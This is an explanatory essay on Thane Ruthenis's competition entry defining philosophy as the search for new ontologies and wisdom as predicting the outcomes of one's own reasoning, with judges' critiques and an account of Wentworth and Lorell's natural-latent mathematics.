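# Thane Ruthenis on Defining Philosophy and Wisdom So That They Can Be Automated

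## The essay and its definition of philosophy

*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an October 2024 essay by Thane Ruthenis, is about what people do when they philosophise or act wisely, and what it would take for a machine to do the same. Ruthenis uses "operationalization" to mean a definition precise enough to guide work and to tell success from failure. He holds that philosophy and wisdom both lack one. He proposes defining philosophical reasoning as the search for new sets of concepts that split some part of the world into pieces people can study separately, and wisdom as the ability to predict where one's own ways of reasoning lead.

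He wrote the essay for a competition with $25,000 in prizes. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) announced it that April with AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the likely course of AI, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Entrants were to ask what automating high-quality thinking about unfamiliar situations would require, and how such automation might or might not come about. Cotton-Barratt worried that people will face new, high-stakes decisions because of AI, and that the ability to automate clever actions could get ahead of the ability to automate wise ones.

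According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition received ninety entries, and the judges agreed more readily on the best four than on their order. The organisers therefore dropped the planned $10,000 first prize and divided $20,000 among the four based on the judges' average views. Rudolf Laine received $7,000 for essays on wisdom as the reuse of past experience and computation, Ruthenis $6,000, Chris Leong $4,000 for essays on training wise AI systems, and Gabriel Recchia $3,000 for *Should we just be building more datasets?* The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit; Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on how AI systems make decisions; and two academic philosophers, Bradford Saad of Oxford and David Manley of the University of Michigan.

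The judges found Ruthenis's entry ambitious and thought-provoking but thin on argument. Nguyen wrote that many of its ideas "felt merely stated instead of argued for", and both she and Saad asked readers to approach it very critically. Their comments concern the submitted draft, which Ruthenis revised after receiving their criticism.

### Why a definition should matter so much

Ruthenis is an independent researcher in agent foundations, a small field that tries to define mathematically what makes something an intelligent agent with goals. His main project, set out in *Research Agenda* (2025), is a method for producing a powerful model of the world that people could read and that would have no goals of its own. The project relies on work by another agent foundations researcher, John Wentworth, on why different minds arrive at the same concepts, and Ruthenis also takes the formal side of his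 definition of philosophy from that work. In an undated progress update on the funding site Manifund, he calls the first step, specifying what a well-structured model of the world is, the project's most "philosophically confusing" part, and he estimates about a fifty per cent chance of having the theory he needs within 2027. His own research is thus an example of the work he describes, in which people search for the right concepts in a field that has none yet.

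His premise is that the missing definitions are the main obstacle both to getting many more people to do good philosophy and to getting machines to do it. Someone who wants to hand over part of a philosophical project, whether to a student or to a program, has to know what the parts are, how to train for them and how to recognise a good result. At present nobody can specify any of this with much confidence.

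That much is fair, but "main obstacle" is a comparative claim, and Ruthenis states it as a belief without comparing it with other candidates. Saad took a different view. Reading the competition entries strengthened his conviction that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to get, and he thought a good deal of progress was possible without them, for example by building datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning or running experiments on how existing systems go wrong. If he is right, a field can advance on rough measures for some time before anyone defines its subject, just as chemists weighed and distilled things long before they had a sound concept of an element.

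### What an ontology is

Ruthenis first loosely describes philosophy as "the study of confusing questions". Someone has intuitions or nagging doubts about a part of reality that no established science covers, and investigates them. If the investigation succeeds, it creates a new field. Physics started as natural philosophy, chemistry developed alongside alchemy, economics came out of moral philosophy, and psychology came out of the philosophy of mind.

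Each of these fields rests on assumptions that separate it from everything else. Physicists look for laws that hold for all matter, while chemists study only the interactions of structures that exist only under fairly mild conditions. Because earlier thinkers set these limits and the limits still work, a physicist does not need training in economics and can mostly ignore the large questions that gave rise to physics.

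Those thinkers handed over what Ruthenis calls an ontology. He means something closer to a conceptual scheme, a small set of concepts that describes a whole domain and supports good predictions about it. Philosophers ordinarily use the word for the study of what exists. In Ruthenis's sense, the ontology of chemistry includes atoms, molecules and reactions, and that of economics includes agents, resources, trades and utility functions, which are numerical rankings of what an agent wants. An ontology also determines which questions about the domain are worth asking.

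A good one has to pass three tests:

- It is *compact*. It has far fewer moving parts than a full description of the domain, and predicting with it takes far less effort.
- It is *accurate*. Its predictions come out roughly right at the coarse level, or their error stays under a known limit.
- It is *comprehensive*. It covers all or nearly all the systems that belong to the domain, using a known and finite family of concepts.

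Comprehensiveness matters most, because the other two are easy to satisfy for a single case. With enough ingenuity, a person can always invent a few entities whose behaviour matches one chemical process. Ruthenis therefore requires that an ontology that works for one process also work for others in the same domain. If "spirits" and "ether" account for one reaction but explaining the next requires molecules, then spirits and ether only describe the first reaction and are not an ontology of chemistry. Statisticians call this fault overfitting.

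His historical example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries thought burning things released. Some materials lose weight when they burn, which fits the theory. Metals gain weight, so in metals phlogiston had to have negative mass. Chemists usually explained how phlogiston interacted with the surrounding air only after an experiment, to account for its result. Each repair to the theory explained one observation but contradicted what the theory needed elsewhere, until no single meaning of the word fit all the cases.

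The example is slightly unfair to phlogiston theory, whose defenders had grouped burning, rusting and breathing as one family of processes. The oxygen chemistry that replaced it kept that grouping. A set of concepts can fail as a whole and still group some things correctly, and a researcher halfway to a new ontology would want to know which groupings to keep. The three tests can be used to evaluate a finished proposal, but they are less helpful for developing one. To make even that evaluation exact, Ruthenis needs mathematics, and he borrows Wentworth's condition that the details of a system become independent of one another once the right concepts are known.

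### Philosophical reasoning and the discipline of philosophy

By this definition, many people outside academic philosophy reason philosophically, a consequence Ruthenis accepts and defends. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network. The field is experimental, but its researchers still have to decide what a network is made of. Single neurons turn out to be poor units of study. Researchers can always break a network's activity on a given input into a few components, but a useful breakdown has to hold for every input, which is the carrying-over requirement again. Chris Olah, a leading researcher in the field, calls such work qualitative research and takes the discovery of surprising structure in the results as a sign that it is going well.

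Ruthenis finds plenty of philosophy in physics too. String theorists ask what the world could be made of, given all the experiments so far, and he considers the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics an even clearer example. He likens his distinction to the one Thomas Kuhn draws in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* between "normal science", which applies a field's existing concepts, and paradigm shifts, which replace them. He also finds the contrast in business. Someone who opens another steel mill knows the product and the customers, while the founder of a start-up may have to work out what kind of thing the company is selling.

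Applying an ontology can be extremely difficult. Tracing how a design fault in a nuclear reactor would affect national energy policies takes knowledge and intelligence, but all the necessary concepts already exist. Finding new concepts is rarer, and Ruthenis thinks it depends more on particular people. Several researchers often reach a well-defined result at nearly the same time, whereas Claude Shannon's theory of information might have come much later without him. The claim is plausible, but this one suggestive case is not enough to establish a pattern.

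Ruthenis distinguishes philosophy as a discipline from philosophical reasoning in general by two features. Philosophers start from the world as a whole, or at least from several fields at once, whereas an interpretability researcher starts from a particular network. Their results also become useful in practice only after several more rounds of philosophical reasoning. One of his examples is anthropics, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist as observers. A satisfactory theory of anthropics would improve probability theory and decision theory, and through them perhaps something practical, but nobody has worked out the intermediate steps. Research on consciousness is in a similar position. He therefore defines the discipline as the continuing effort to find the topmost ontology, the one that divides reality into subjects.

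This definition gives Ruthenis an explanation for the old complaint that philosophy never solves anything. On this account, solving a philosophical problem means finding concepts that let people study a domain separately from the rest of the world. The work then no longer requires reasoning about the world as a whole, so it no longer counts as philosophy. Specialists who could never have defined the domain themselves take it up, and money follows when uses appear.

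Ruthenis gives a small modern example from research on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers rewrote the mathematics of a one-layer transformer so that one part determines which earlier words the network uses and another determines what information it takes from them. Recognizing that such a split might exist, and then finding it, required a deep understanding of the whole design, but studying either part afterwards does not.

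Ruthenis therefore recommends that metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, split off from philosophy into its own field, as physics did. With an ontology of philosophical work, people could specialise in it, teach it in a standard form, measure how projects are doing and explain to funders what they are paying for.

Ruthenis's explanation is partly true by definition, since his definition of philosophy implies that solved problems leave it. His more substantive claim is that subjects leave because someone found a good ontology for them, and the histories of physics and chemistry fit that reasonably well. It is less clear why ethics and the theory of knowledge have stayed in philosophy for well over two thousand years. Either the right concepts for them are unusually hard to find, or the people who work on them are looking for something other than concepts.

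### Ethics as a search for concepts

Ruthenis takes the first view, and his treatment of ethics, which he admits is very compressed, shows what it commits him to. He assumes that moral philosophy starts from moral feelings, such as the feeling that an act is unjust or a person is good. He explains these feelings with a simple picture of the brain. In this picture, people learn many value functions over their lives, especially in childhood. Each function takes in a perception or a thought and returns a signal of how good or bad it is, based on what has led to reward or its opposite in the past. People feel the signal, but they cannot find out by introspection what the function responds to.

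One job of moral philosophy is to find out what causes a moral feeling. If stealing feels wrong to somebody, the feeling might be a response to unfairness or to the danger of getting caught. To check, the person can imagine a theft that no one could ever discover. If it still feels wrong, fear of getting caught was not the feeling's only cause. Philosophers have long used thought experiments like this one, and Ruthenis gives an attractive account of their purpose, which is to hold one possible cause fixed while varying another, as a laboratory experiment does.

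The reasoner then moves to more abstract concepts. Someone who dislikes stealing, killing and making people cry may find that an unwillingness to hurt people covers all three. Applying the same procedure to many people's value systems would yield the values of a society, and eventually "human values" as such. At every stage the reasoner looks for what a set of examples have in common, as when recognising a tree from several angles.

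Ethics concerns what ought to be, but a summary of what people feel only describes what is. Ruthenis addresses this by confining the "ought" to the choice of data. A society working out the values it wants to strive for may exclude violent criminals, and a person deciding who to become may set aside violent impulses. Everything after that choice is ordinary description. He concludes that ethical reasoning, at least in what he calls its philosophical rather than political aspects, works the same way as reasoning elsewhere.

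The division leaves most of the difficulty in choosing the data, so a sceptic could accept Ruthenis's whole descriptive procedure and still say that the hard part of ethics comes before it. Many long-running disputes in ethics are about which feelings to count. Most people feel more strongly about a neighbour in need than about a stranger abroad. One philosopher treats that as evidence about what we owe to whom, another as a bias to correct for. Better summarising won't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what to summarise. Ruthenis does mention that people often discard data because of further values, which are values about values. Those could presumably be recovered in the same way as the rest, but someone would have to choose the data for that too.

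### Does the definition fit philosophy?

Manley thought well of the essay's two central ideas but doubted that they define what Ruthenis says they define. In his comments, which AI Impacts published with the results, he suggests reading the account of ontologies as a description of one characteristic activity of philosophers, which other theorists often engage in too. Scientists also choose between ontologies in their work, as when theoretical physicists argue about whether strings are among the basic entities of physics, or when psychologists argue about how to classify mental traits so as to predict behaviour and illness.

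Philosophers of physics, by contrast, mostly ask how the competing ontologies relate to the reality behind them, Manley says, particularly where physicists may have reached a limit beyond which no observation could decide between the candidates. The two fields differ in the "presence or absence of in-principle empirical evidence". The philosophy of mind differs from psychology in the same way, since its questions are harder to settle by experiment.

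The competition's organisers had defined philosophy in nearly the same way. Cotton-Barratt used the word to mean the attempt to find answers by thinking when one cannot observe them. But he classed the ability to notice bad assumptions in an old ontology as wisdom rather than philosophy.

Saad objected more broadly that the definition seemed to him to capture "at best" a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy. He suspected that its most useful target was something else, perhaps the development of conceptual schemes. He also thought the entry's theorising about philosophy didn't show much familiarity with its history or practice.

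Ruthenis has a good reply to half of this. He can say that a physicist who wonders about strings is reasoning philosophically but is not therefore a philosopher, because philosophy as a discipline begins with the world as a whole. His theory predicts the physics example, so the example doesn't count against it. The final version of the essay also claims less than the draft. In the abstract he submitted, he defined philosophy as "the process of deriving novel ontologies". In the published summary, he attributes that process to one algorithm that he believes is central to philosophical thinking, and Manley could agree with most of that.

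The other half stands, because the distinction between reasoning and discipline concerns scope, while Manley's concerns evidence. The two distinctions diverge in the philosophy of physics, which deals with a single science. By Ruthenis's criterion it hardly belongs to the discipline of philosophy, although philosophers have practised it for generations. The interpretations of quantum mechanics are a harder case. Ruthenis lists them as a search for an ontology, but the leading interpretations agree about nearly every experiment that anyone could carry out, so his test of accuracy cannot rank them. Compactness is a weak tiebreaker when the parties dispute what counts as simple. Ruthenis notes that researchers are trying to prove that any two equally small and equally accurate descriptions are fundamentally the same. If they succeed, he could say that there was nothing left to decide, though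 many philosophers of physics would answer that their question was whether there was.

Scope also doesn't help with the parts of philosophy in which nobody is proposing new concepts. Philosophers spend much of their time checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, looking for a counterexample to a principle, or asking what would justify a belief that everyone already holds. Some of this work helps in the search for better concepts, and Ruthenis could argue that his definition covers that part, but he would have trouble arguing that it covers all of it.

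Manley's objection matters for automating philosophy, not just for defining the word. The three tests of an ontology compare it with the world by making predictions for a new system and checking whether they hold. Where such comparisons are possible, a machine could in principle learn from them, and its builders could use Ruthenis's definition to decide roughly what to reward. If Manley and Cotton-Barratt are right about which questions are philosophical, then typical philosophical questions are those for which no such comparison is available.

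## The mathematical test for a good set of concepts

Ruthenis wants concepts that split a domain into parts people can study separately, and he uses probability theory to state what "separately" means. Write L for the low-level variables, which are the details an ontology has to summarise, and H for the high-level variables, which are the concepts that summarise them. The condition Ruthenis takes from Wentworth is

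P(L | H) = ∏ P(Lᵢ | H)

The left side is the probability of all the details together, given the concepts, and the right side is the product of each detail's probability given the same concepts. If the two sides are equal, someone who knows H learns nothing about one part of L by looking at the other parts. Ruthenis also writes this as P(Lᵢ | (L \ Lᵢ) ∧ H) = P(Lᵢ | H), where L \ Lᵢ means every low-level variable except Lᵢ. Wentworth calls this condition mediation, because whatever the parts have in common has to pass through H.

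L can be the parts of one thing. An observer can infer a lot about one small patch of a spinning gear from a patch on the far side, since both are made of the same steel and turn at the same speed. Once the observer knows the material and the speed, only each patch's own tiny defects are left to learn. L can also be many things of one kind, such as individual trees. H is then the general idea of a tree, with the usual range of shapes and materials, and what remains to learn about a particular tree is how many leaves it has. The same equation covers both summarising a system and forming a category. It also applies repeatedly, because the concepts from one round can serve as the details for the next. For example, a reader can condense the sentences of a book into a plot, and the plots of many books into a genre.

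What the patches of a gear share is a fact about the gear. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for this reason, very different minds arrive at roughly the same H, whatever their goals. Ruthenis states the hypothesis for any set of low-level variables, which is too strong.

### Finding concepts and using them

In these terms, philosophical reasoning means deriving H from L, while applying an existing ontology means moving between the levels, in either direction, once H is known. An analyst who estimates how the poisoning of one politician would change relations between countries moves up, from details to the large-scale state. Engineers who turn a reactor's specification into instructions for manufacturers move down. Predicting the consequences of an asteroid strike requires moving down to orbits, weather and chemistry, then back up to the world as a whole.

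Ruthenis thinks derivation is the harder computation because it seems to require searching among candidates, while moving between levels only requires evaluating a known function.

He draws that contrast too sharply, because exact inference in a large network of probabilities can be intractable even for someone who knows every variable and link. A better way to separate the two activities is by whether the reasoner knows in advance what sort of thing the answer will mention. Someone predicting the effects of an asteroid knows to expect things such as temperatures and harvests, while someone looking for H doesn't know what to expect.

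### What the formula leaves out

Some useless concepts also satisfy the formula, as a small example shows. Toss three fair coins and call the results S, N₁ and N₂. Let the low-level variables be X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂). S is the concept we want here, and it satisfies the formula because, once S is known, the only new information in X₁ is N₁, which is independent of X₂.

But X₁ also satisfies the formula. If X₁ itself is the concept, someone who knows its value can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂. The choice H = L, which repeats all the details, satisfies the formula for the same reason. Ruthenis excludes H = L in his prose by requiring an ontology to be compact. It is less clear that this requirement excludes X₁, which holds two of the three tosses and is therefore smaller than the full description.

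Wentworth and Lorell (2025) remove both in *Natural Latents* by adding a condition they call redundancy, which requires that each low-level variable be enough on its own to work out H. A concept that satisfies mediation and redundancy together is a natural latent. (In statistics, a latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations.) Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know the temperature, distant chunks reveal nothing more about each other. Ruthenis uses the term "natural latent" in his essay, but his equation for it states only mediation.

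Both conditions allow degrees of failure, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. For the three-coin example the errors are:

| Candidate for H | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 1 bit |
| X₁ and X₂ together (H = L) | 0 | 1 bit |
| A constant, which carries no information | 1 bit | 0 |

X₁ fails redundancy because a person who sees only X₂ can read off S but has to guess N₁. The constant passes redundancy because anyone can work it out from either variable, but it fails mediation because it does not account for the toss that X₁ and X₂ share. A concept therefore fails mediation if it holds too little information and fails redundancy if it holds too much.

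The example also helps with a worry that Manley raised in the comments published by AI Impacts. He was unsure how the model should handle incompatible realisations of one concept, such as two different leaf counts for the same tree, since they seemed to him to give probabilities of zero. The Lᵢ avoid this problem because they are different variables, one for each tree, and one tree's leaf count is compatible with any leaf count of another. In the same way, N₁ cannot be both heads and tails, but either result can occur with either result of N₂. Manley would be right if the Lᵢ were rival descriptions of a single tree. Learning that the tree has 40,000 leaves would then reduce the probability of 40,001 to zero, and the equation would fail for any H that left both counts possible.

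Manley also wished Ruthenis had explained how independence relates to the qualities philosophers of science usually want in a theory, especially predictive and explanatory power. There is a fairly good answer for prediction, because a concept that mediates perfectly loses nothing that would help predict one part of L from another, and the mediation error measures how much an imperfect concept loses. Independence is a weaker guide to explanatory power, because S passes the test whether it caused the matching halves of X₁ and X₂ or X₁ merely copied its half from X₂.

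### Translating between two minds

Redundancy also determines when one mind can be sure of finding its own concepts in another. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different concepts, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her concept can be worked out from the value of Bob's, whatever concept Bob uses.

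She has that guarantee if her concept is also redundant. Since X₁ and X₂ each reveal it, it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's concept accounts for everything they have in common. So Bob's concept must contain hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, using the trivial candidates from the table. Bob could use X₁ itself as his concept, so for Alice to keep her guarantee, X₁ must reveal her concept. He could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ must reveal it too, which makes her concept redundant. Two agents who both use natural latents over the same variables therefore have equivalent concepts, since each concept contains the other.

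If only Alice's concept is natural, the guarantee holds in only one direction. If she uses S and Bob uses X₁, his concept contains hers, but nobody can recover N₁ from S.

Real concepts fit only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their results that tolerate error, and they give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant because the second is almost always the same, and knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits. This is a useful bound, since the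 uncertainty would be a full bit without any information about the coin. The bounds get worse as the number of variables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches.

Scientists moving from one ontology to another might use the result as a partial guide to which concepts to keep. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory explains everything that connects those parts, then any natural latent over them will reappear in the new theory.

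The theorems assume a lot, though. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions and divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. The theorems also don't prove that minds will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer only a plausible reason to expect this, which is that a natural latent is the smallest concept that mediates, so a system that can pass along only limited information would tend to settle on it.

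The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore still depends on evidence. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they did not already divide up the world much as their parents do. They also cite work that found concepts inside neural networks that people can recognise, successful attempts to merge separately tuned networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues arguing that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. Ruthenis also considers convergence among networks well supported.

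This is good evidence that concepts converge, but weaker evidence about why. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and many networks share training data and have similar designs. Two such networks might agree because there is only one sensible way to divide the world into concepts, or because both learned the same human habits of description. Wentworth's conjecture needs the first explanation, but we can't tell it apart from the second by comparing networks that learned from the same kind of material.

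### When no natural latent exists

A natural latent does not always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Two variables have an exact one only if some quantity can be read off either variable with certainty and the variables are independent given that quantity. Two fair coins that agree 90 per cent of the time have no such quantity. Heads on the first coin can occur with heads or tails on the second, so if each coin alone fixed the quantity, both results on the second coin would have to give the same value. The quantity would then be a constant, and knowing a constant does not make the coins independent, since they carry information about each other.

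The approximate options are poor too. The constant has a mediation error of about 0.53 bits, and a copy of either coin has a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits. Both options exist for any pair of variables, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* uses this fact to derive a general upper bound on the errors. An approximate natural latent therefore always exists formally, but the approximation can be so loose that it guarantees very little.

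This undermines an inference in Ruthenis's essay. He argues that if researchers have not converged on an H, no proposed H is correct, because none reliably makes the low-level variables independent. His example is psychology, where specialists favour different accounts of the mind, each of which explains only some phenomena. Ruthenis takes this disagreement as evidence that the right framework has yet to be found.

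The two coins show another reason disagreement can persist. One theorist proposes that the second coin copies the first and gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. Another proposes a hidden coin that both visible coins copy, each with an error rate of about 5.3 per cent. Both theories fit the observations perfectly, and both make the coins independent given the proposed concept. No further data on the two coins would favour either theorist, and there is no exact natural latent for them to converge on. Psychologists have a roughly similar dispute about depression. Some treat it as an underlying condition that causes sleeplessness and low mood, and others as a network of symptoms that cause one another.

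Ruthenis could reply that the theorists should measure more. If there is a hidden coin, they can look for further copies of it. A majority vote among three copies would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, so two separate groups of three would agree in about 98 per cent of cases, and the hidden coin would come much closer to being a natural latent. The reply is sound if such copies exist. Disagreement therefore supports Ruthenis's diagnosis when the best candidate's errors shrink as researchers add measurements. If the errors do not shrink, there may be no single right ontology over those variables, and the researchers may have to change what they measure.

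### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Real concepts may also contain noise. If we attach the result of an unrelated coin toss, R, to S from the three-coin example, the pair (S, R) still mediates. It fails redundancy because neither X₁ nor X₂ contains any information about R, but it meets a looser requirement, that someone who has seen either variable can learn nothing more about the concept from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that meets the looser requirement a stochastic natural latent, and one that each variable fully determines a deterministic natural latent.

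Stochastic latents are easier to detect in a dataset, because a researcher can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic latents, however, give a much cleaner guarantee of translation. It would therefore be very useful if finding a stochastic latent showed that a deterministic one exists. This implication is simple to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but surprisingly hard to prove when they hold approximately.

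In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof for the approximate case, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They concluded that the deterministic latent's errors would be at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the online version of *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. The flaw didn't affect their theorems about Alice and Bob, which already concern deterministic latents. But they could no longer be sure that the theorems also covered the noisier concepts people are likely to find in data.

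In August 2026 Lorell re-established the result for two variables after about a month of work with AI models, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The new proof shows that the deterministic latent's errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic latent's errors. Other contributors have reduced the factor to 96 and proved versions for more than two variables, and numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2. The size of the factor matters in practice because, for a pair of single coins, a factor of 96 gives a better bound than the constant or a copy only if the original errors add up to less than about 0.005 bits.

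### The missing search procedure

This mathematics provides a way to test a proposed H, but not a way to find one. Ruthenis's intuition is that people find new ontologies through what he calls "babble-and-prune", in which they generate candidate decompositions half at random and discard those that fail. They need a large stock of concrete examples to do this. Since people do sometimes succeed, he infers that unknown heuristics must narrow the search. He also leaves open how to choose L, such as how anyone knows to draw the boundary around the gear or to put only trees in the collection of trees. His one suggestion is to look for a set of variables that has a natural latent worth having. Even a hundred variables have more than 10³⁰ subsets, so this search is hopeless without further guidance.

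Eleven months later, in his *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis divided the task into three subproblems. He calls the first abstraction-learning: given the right low-level variables, find the concepts that summarise them. In September 2025 he described the theory for this as well developed and the problem as highly tractable. His method, which he sets out in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, has four steps:

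1. For every subset of the variables, define a new variable that holds whatever all the members of the subset share.
2. If a larger subset also shares some of that information, remove it from the smaller subset's variable.
3. Delete every variable that ends up empty.
4. Arrange the rest in a hierarchy, with the most widely shared information at the top.

Applied to X₁ and X₂, the method puts S at the top and N₁ and N₂ below it, which is the right answer.

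The concept "dog" is harder to handle. No single atom is enough to identify a dog, so "dog" is not redundant over the atoms, although a strand of DNA, the skull or the bark would each be enough. According to Ruthenis, these features carry synergistic information, which a group of variables contains together but no member contains alone. For example, whether two coins match can be determined only by looking at both. He therefore adds a synergistic variable for every subset of variables before running the four steps, and treats "dog" as a natural latent over features such as DNA and skull shape. The gear in his original essay avoids this problem only because every patch of a gear carries the shared information by itself.

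He admits that the addition works against the aim of finding the shortest possible description, since two coins now need three variables to describe them. He also lacks exact definitions of "redundant" and "synergistic" for more than a few variables, as does the established branch of information theory that his method resembles. A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* pointed him to a recent result that appears to rule out a fully general decomposition of that kind. And because the method works through every subset, it would need shortcuts to run on a realistic problem. Calling the theory "well developed" seems generous, though it specifies what a solution would look like much more precisely than the essay did.

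Ruthenis calls the second subproblem "truesight". The problem is that the same concept can correspond to different low-level variables from one observation to the next. For example, the words on a newspaper's front page refer to different events each day, and the light-sensitive cells in an eye respond to whatever the eye faces. A learner has to recognise a familiar structure in a new place before it can count the observation as another example of that structure. Ruthenis thought he understood this problem conceptually but had not yet formalised it.

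The third subproblem, dataset-assembly, is the old question of how to choose L. Learning a concept takes many examples of it, but picking out the examples seems to require already having the concept. Ruthenis calls this subproblem "basically greenfield" in the *Research Agenda*, and in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* he says he has not yet done much work on it. Anyone who takes up a confusing question that no science covers faces this problem first, because they have to decide what counts as an instance of what confuses them.

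## Wisdom as predicting where one's own reasoning leads

Ruthenis's account of wisdom also depends on grouping cases, but here the cases are pieces of a person's own reasoning. He starts from five groups of examples, many of which contrast a wise response with one he calls "smart-but-unwise".

- People can consider *second-order effects*. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for the organs, and a count of lives favours doing it. But if doctors behaved like this in general, frightened people would stop seeking treatment, and there would be more suffering in the long run.
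- They can learn from *their own track record*. Someone who once mistook a thoughtless act for hatred is slower to draw that conclusion the next time.
- They can consider *what sort of person a decision makes them*. A pacifist may take any number of pills, each of which earns him a million dollars and makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. After ten pills, a man who is 10 per cent more willing to kill decides about the eleventh.
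- They can *defer to common sense*. An investor who thinks a share is mispriced starts from the market price and adjusts it, rather than working out a value from scratch.
- They can take *the outside view*, which means judging a case by how similar ones turned out. A physicist with a revolutionary theory can be excited about it and still expect a decent chance of an error in the derivation.

Ruthenis finds the same three steps in all five groups. A person first reaches a plan or conclusion that looks right by object-level heuristics, the rules of thumb for inferring causes or choosing actions. They then think of it as one of a class of similar ones. Finally, they predict how it will turn out using meta-level heuristics, rules of thumb about how well such reasoning works in practice.

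His most familiar example is a person reading in bed at 1:00 a.m. with an early appointment ahead. One more chapter takes 15 minutes, and going to sleep at 1:15 instead of 1:00 makes almost no difference, so the reader continues. At 1:15 the same argument is just as good. By 6:40 the reader has used it about 23 times and lost 5 hours and 40 minutes of sleep. The reader was right that each chapter would take about 15 minutes, but considered only the sleep lost to one more chapter and not the sleep lost by reasoning this way after every chapter.

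A week later, the reader could avoid the mistake by also knowing p, the chance of going on after each chapter. Someone who starts a chapter reads 1/(1 − p) chapters on average. If p is 0.5, that is two chapters, or half an hour. If p is 0.95, it is 20 chapters, or five hours. A reader with a p of 0.5 probably has time to start another chapter, but one with a p of 0.95 should put the book down.

Cotton-Barratt had the same kind of failure in mind when he announced the competition. He described wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. In his typical example of an unwise plan, each step follows cleverly from the one before, but together the steps work against the original goal.

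### Reasoning backwards from effects to causes

To define wisdom more exactly, Ruthenis introduces a toy model of an agent. The agent takes in observations and works backwards to their causes. For example, it can go from the light reaching its eye to an image, from the image to a news article it contains, and from the article to who wrote it, what events it describes and what caused them. The agent also plans backwards, from a goal to whatever would bring it about, then to whatever controls that, until it reaches an action it can take. Between inferring causes and planning, it simulates forwards to predict what will happen while it is still deciding.

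Ruthenis points out that planning and inference become even more alike if we treat a goal as a probability distribution. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, and define a target distribution q(x) = exp(u(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent's actions lead to outcomes with probabilities p(x), then

∑ p(x) u(x) = log Z + ∑ p(x) log q(x)

The left side is expected utility. The last sum is the negative of the cross-entropy between p and q, a standard measure of how badly q predicts outcomes drawn from p. Since log Z is fixed, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is lowest when p puts all its probability on the outcome that q makes most likely, so minimising it doesn't mean that the agent tries to make the world match q.

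An object-level heuristic in this model has the form Y → X. Y is something in the world, X is whatever causes it, and the heuristic takes Y as its input and returns X. Since causes in the world run from X to Y, the heuristic inverts them. Ruthenis writes wisdom as an inversion of that inversion:

(Y → X) → Y

The input is now a whole heuristic, and the output is the outcome of being an agent who uses it. Suppose someone uses a heuristic to choose an action meant to bring about an outcome y. A wise person predicts the outcome y′ of being someone who relies on that heuristic, and treats a gap between y and y′ as a warning. In the example of the reader, y is being asleep by 1:15 and y′ is being awake at 6:40. A gap can arise because the heuristic is wrong about the world, because the agent will use it repeatedly, or because other people respond to agents who use it. Simulating a single action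 would reveal only the first kind of gap.

Someone who predicts that their reasoning will end badly still has to work out what to do instead. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an earlier essay from the online forum LessWrong, tells the pill story about Gandhi. He is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, but once he is only 95 per cent his original self, he is comfortable with dropping to 90, and so on until he is killing everyone he sees. Yet refusing the first pill also seems odd, because he would get a million dollars for a change that hardly anyone would notice. The essay suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Ruthenis's formula would show that taking pills for as long as the next few seem harmless ends badly, but Gandhi would still have to think of the stopping point himself.

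### When other people know the policy

Blackmail shows why the prediction has to include what other people know about the person reasoning. In Ruthenis's example, Alice is known to be careful and minimise risk, while Carol is known to become violent at the slightest offence. A criminal who wants $10,000 will threaten Alice rather than Carol, because Alice will weigh the consequences and pay.

Suppose that paying would cost the victim $10,000 and refusing would cost $200,000. Anyone who considers only the current threat should pay. But let a be the yearly chance that criminals threaten a known payer, and b the chance that they threaten a known refuser. The payer loses an average of $10,000 × a each year and the refuser $200,000 × b, so refusing is the better policy if b is less than a twentieth of a. If criminals can't tell payers from refusers, a and b are equal and Alice is right to pay.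 Predicting which policy is better therefore requires considering what the criminals know.

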